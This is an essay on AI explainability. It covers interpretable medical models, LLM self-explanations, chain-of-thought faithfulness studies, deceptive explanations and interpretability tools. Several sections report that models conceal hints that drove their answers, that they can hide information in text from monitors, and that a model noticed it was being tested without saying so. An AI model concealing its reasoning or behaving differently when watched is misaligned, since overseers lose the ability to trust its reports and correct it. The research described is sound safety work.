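Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of patients correctly on their own. An opaque system is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it for only half of their patients. An interpretable system is right 86% of the time, and doctors follow it for nine patients in ten. If doctors choose at random when to follow the system, they diagnose more patients correctly with the less accurate, interpretable system (84.9%) than with the opaque one (82.5%).

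The result depends on how doctors behave. If they followed both systems every time, the opaque one would be better by four points. Hatherley and colleagues admit that a preference for interpretable systems may be a prejudice, though they think designers would still have to take it into account. Cadario and colleagues' results suggest that a brief explanation might weaken such a prejudice, at least among patients. Doctors also may not use an interpretable model well. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing its errors. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that interpretable systems may do better in some cases, which can be tested by comparing patients' health under both systems. London could accept that, since he wants trials to measure benefits to patients.

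They also doubt that interpretability reduces accuracy much, citing Rudin's argument that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. Grote is less optimistic about medical images, where deep networks have produced the major advances. Grote compares post hoc explanation, reliability and interpretable design by whether each helps people judge how a model will perform elsewhere and whether each helps doctors work with the model. Grote prefers a moderate form of interpretable design, which builds readable components into a deep network.

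One neural network assesses breast lesions by comparing parts of a mammogram with typical examples that it learned with the help of radiologists' markings. A doctor can see which example the network matched and judge whether the resemblance is real. A standard measure of performance is the chance of rating a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Radiologists scored 0.91 on this measure, and the network scored about 0.84.

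Grote accepts that the choice may come down to values. Some people will prefer systems that "perform miraculously well under certain conditions but can go horribly wrong", and others will prefer less impressive but more stable ones. Grote prefers stability because medical mistakes are so harmful.

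## What language models say about their own reasoning

Zerilli and colleagues argued that AI systems can explain their decisions much as people do, and chatbots now seem to do this. A loan officer can ask a chatbot whether to approve an application. If the answer is no, the officer can ask why and get a fluent paragraph about the applicant's past default. This explanation needs no separate method such as LIME or SHAP, and it reads like something a colleague might write.

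A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one word or part of a word at a time. When the officer asks "Why did you say that?", the model answers by continuing the conversation in the same way, without looking up a record of the calculation that led to the refusal. Because it learned from texts that people wrote, its answer will probably resemble the explanations people give in such conversations. The explanation may be true, but nothing in this procedure guarantees it.

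### Sarkar's case against self-explanations

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes this into an argument:

1. An explanation of how a model produced an output has to draw on facts about that process, such as the model's weights, training data or internal activity.
2. A self-explanation comes from running the model again to predict more text.
3. The model has no access to those facts during the second run.
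4. So a self-explanation cannot reflect how the model produced the output.

Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single message makes no difference. Sarkar finds even the word "rationalization" too generous, because it suggests that the model reflected on what it had done. Sarkar instead proposes "exoplanations", since these statements come from outside the process they seem to describe.

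The third premise is too strong. In most language models, each new word depends on internal activity that the model computed for earlier words, including the words of its first answer. Some information about how it reached that answer is therefore available when it writes the explanation, although the model may not use it. In October 2025, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic publishes research on the internals of its Claude models, presented evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a way of training models to report behaviours they had learned in earlier training. These results count against the claim that a chatbot's explanations of its own reasoning cannot be accurate, though they don't show that its everyday explanations are accurate.

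Sarkar classes LIME and SHAP as genuine explanations of a model's mechanism, although LIME doesn't use the model's internals. Unlike a self-explanation, LIME tests the model's behaviour by changing the inputs and reporting what happens. The loan officer can run such a test by hand. If the chatbot gives the default as its reason, the officer can delete the default from the application and ask again in a new conversation.

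A second output from the same model is not independent evidence about the first. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. The lawyer had asked for confirmation, not an explanation, but relying on a model's explanation of its own output is the same mistake.

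Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can be useful if the interface labels them honestly. A chatbot asked to explain itself could reply that it is unable to, and then offer arguments for and against its previous answer. The loan officer could then compare the cases for approving and refusing the loan with the applicant's file. Sarkar expects this to encourage critical thinking, and cites an experiment in which people judged arguments better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. Sarkar does not test the disclaimer itself.

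This proposal fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps people catch mistakes only if it makes the answer easier to check. Sarkar gives the example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users need to know what a formula does, and an account of the network that wrote it would probably confuse them.

### Testing the reasoning that comes before an answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce it at length. A chain of thought has a clear advantage over an explanation written afterwards because it can help cause the answer, since the model takes it as input while producing that answer.

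Researchers usually test whether the written reasoning is faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed biases in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority, without mentioning them in their reasoning.

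In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, decided whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. Five of the hints consisted of added text:

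| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags listed this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

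Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size predicted its rate poorly. For example, one model with 32 billion weights acknowledged 56.3% and another of the same size acknowledged 81.0%.

These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. Both tested DeepSeek-R1, and Young found a rate of 74.8%, compared with Anthropic's 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. The choice of judge alone can change the rate substantially. When Young used a method that counted any mention of the hint and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Reasoning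 that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds could count as acknowledgement under one method but not the other.

The lowest rate in the table may also be partly an artefact. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and 186 answers switched to it. Some of those switches were probably due to chance, since small changes to a prompt can change an answer. If as many as 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also due to chance, and the reasoning in those cases did not mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50%.

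Young found a larger gap between the reasoning and the final answer. A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A less sinister explanation is that the prompts told them to select one option, and a reply that gives only a letter cannot mention the hint. But a user who sees only that reply will still not learn about the hint.

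Models may also acknowledge harmful hints more often than helpful ones. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader would find it harder to notice an unacknowledged helpful hint, because the answer contains no error to raise suspicion.

### Leaving something out

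Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not explainability. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning helps people communicate with models and watch for undesired behaviour. But they warn against relying on it alone, and want researchers to develop causal tests of whether it matches what happens inside the model.

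Zaman and Srivastava object to the evidence from hints, arguing that a network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so a few sentences describing it must leave things out. Reasoning that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful, like the statement "Without the default, the score would have been 0".

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small language models. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the text had affected those answers. In another test, they made a model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the three models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test was possible. They also found that a hint can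 influence an answer through reasoning that doesn't mention it.

This is good evidence that the written reasoning often affects the answer. But reasoning can affect an answer and still mislead people about what led to it. Suppose an application includes a note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. The chatbot writes a paragraph about the applicant's short time in their job, then recommends refusal. Without the paragraph, it would have recommended approval, so the paragraph would pass the three-dots test. However, the chatbot wrote the paragraph only because of the note, and an applicant who reads it will not learn that the manager's dislike influenced the recommendation.

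Whether such an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. An officer can use incomplete reasoning to check that the chatbot added up the applicant's debts correctly, but someone investigating discrimination needs the part that is missing.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main result is less convincing. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that many of the chains that left out the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would also reach about 90% after 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.9), and a loan officer normally reads only one chain of thought. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%, and for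 two less obvious kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly helped.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning is easier to defend when a model cannot do the task without it. Suppose a bank asks a model to work out from three years of statements whether an applicant can afford a loan. If the model can only get the right total by writing down each month's income and spending, those figures have to appear in the text, and an auditor can check them. In hint tests, by contrast, a model can copy an option from the hint without working anything out, so low scores on them are weak evidence about written reasoning in long calculations.

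Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, similarly argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it does not perfectly mirror the computation. A monitor can work from an incomplete account of what the model did, as long as the text contains warning signs when something is going wrong.

The defence depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning to do the task, and this is changing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, auditors will be able to rely on written reasoning only for increasingly hard tasks.

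Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, people may not be able to read all of that reasoning. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text, so that later steps can use it but human readers can't see it. The bank's model might also write out every sum correctly but leave out why it treated one applicant's irregular income as a risk and another's as normal.

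### Explanations of false claims

A self-explanation can also persuade people of things that are false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only verdicts, while others also saw explanations. Both groups saw some wrong verdicts.

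GPT-3, an early language model, generated the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers called an explanation deceptive if it supported the wrong verdict. They filtered the explanations for quality, so the ones they used were better than a random sample of the model's output.

Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation.

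Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing people's ratings by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference has a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is the novelty of false news. If people's first ratings were mostly right, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. For example, someone who first rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. Comparing deceptive explanations with wrong verdicts given without explanations provides better evidence, because both had the same room to change ratings.

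Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that they could be true without supporting the verdict, as in "This bridge collapsed because it opened in 1960". Invalid explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones, roughly the amount that deceptive explanations had added on average. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. So readers can sometimes notice that an argument doesn't work, which gives slight support to Sarkar's hope that exoplanations could prompt critical thinking. But readers can't tell that a valid argument has false premises unless they know the facts, and current models write far better arguments than GPT-3 did.

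These explanations were about the news, not about how GPT-3 worked, but users can easily confuse the two. "I refused because the applicant has defaulted before" claims both that the applicant has defaulted and that this is why the model refused. A reader who finds the first claim convincing may accept the second without any evidence. Users are more likely to rely too much on a model when it can supply a good argument for whatever it has just said.

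### Studying the inside of the model

If a model's own words are unreliable evidence, researchers could examine its internals instead. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do and how they work together. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that for complex systems it can provide something that no collection of ordinary XAI methods can:

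1. To use an AI system safely where mistakes are serious, people need to anticipate how it will behave in situations nobody has tried.
2. Testing cannot cover every possible input.
3. Methods such as LIME and counterfactual explanations each answer a narrow question, and their answers do not add up to an account of the whole system.
4. An account of how the system's parts produce its behaviour does allow people to anticipate new cases.
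5. So researchers need to look for such an account.

Their main example of an unforeseen failure is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who studied the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

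CLIP is a good example of how studying a model's internals helps with testing, because knowledge of the neurons suggests which tests to run. Anyone can discover the fault by labelling an apple, but only if they think to do so. The hospital that tested a model for Covid-19 had the same problem with the labels on its X-rays.

Kästner and Crook describe one successful investigation. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found a group of neurons that seemed to detect curves. They generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families, and traced the connections back to the input. They found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and others combine the lines into curves. They then checked that the neurons responded to curves of any colour and not just to particular curved objects.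 Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same procedure, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original did.

Few explanations in XAI have passed a test as demanding as this last one. A wrong account of the curve neurons would be unlikely to produce a working copy, whereas a saliency map can look right just because it traces the outline of a bird. This kind of research can therefore answer critics who doubt that post hoc explanations are faithful to the model. But the account covers about 50,000 weights that detect curves in the first five layers of an old image model, and Kästner and Crook mention that GPT-3 has 175 billion.

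They reply that researchers do not need to study each weight, because patterns recur across a network and software can do part of the work. They also think the task is easier than understanding a brain, since researchers can read every weight and run any experiment. They accept that the work is expensive and suggest that it may be worth doing only for high-stakes uses.

Lindsey's update is a setback for the more ambitious version of the programme. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how those interact, which is very close to what Kästner and Crook recommend. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as its members Nanda,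 Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Neither team has concluded that models' internal workings are unimportant. Lindsey says that looking inside models is becoming more urgent because their written reasoning reveals less. The change of plan is a reason to doubt that researchers will soon understand a leading model as a whole, but not a reason to doubt Kästner and Crook's claim that such an understanding would be valuable.

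Cammarata, who worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Based on a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

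Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if the percentages are right, a list of what each neuron does does not yet explain how the neurons combine. Rozenblit and Keil found that people who can name the parts of a device are prone to overestimate how well they understand its mechanism, and researchers may make the same mistake. Others are helping by testing whether the knowledge is useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but could help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model.

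### Translating internal activity into words

The tools that Lindsey considers most promising bring back the problem of self-explanation in a new form, because they use a language model to describe what happens inside a language model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and has to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

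This gives the descriptions a connection to the model's internals that an ordinary self-explanation may lack, because a description unrelated to the numbers would not help the second copy reconstruct them. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a sentence gives the second copy the right information but is false as a human reader would understand it.

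Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings with other methods. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor who read only the model's output could have mistaken good behaviour during a test for good behaviour in general. Anthropic also reported finding a kind of internal workspace in Claude that holds thoughts that do not appear in its output.

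According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. For now, they are more useful for raising suspicions that people can test. If such a tool described the loan officer's chatbot as thinking about an applicant's surname, the bank could change the surname, run the application again and see whether the recommendation changed.
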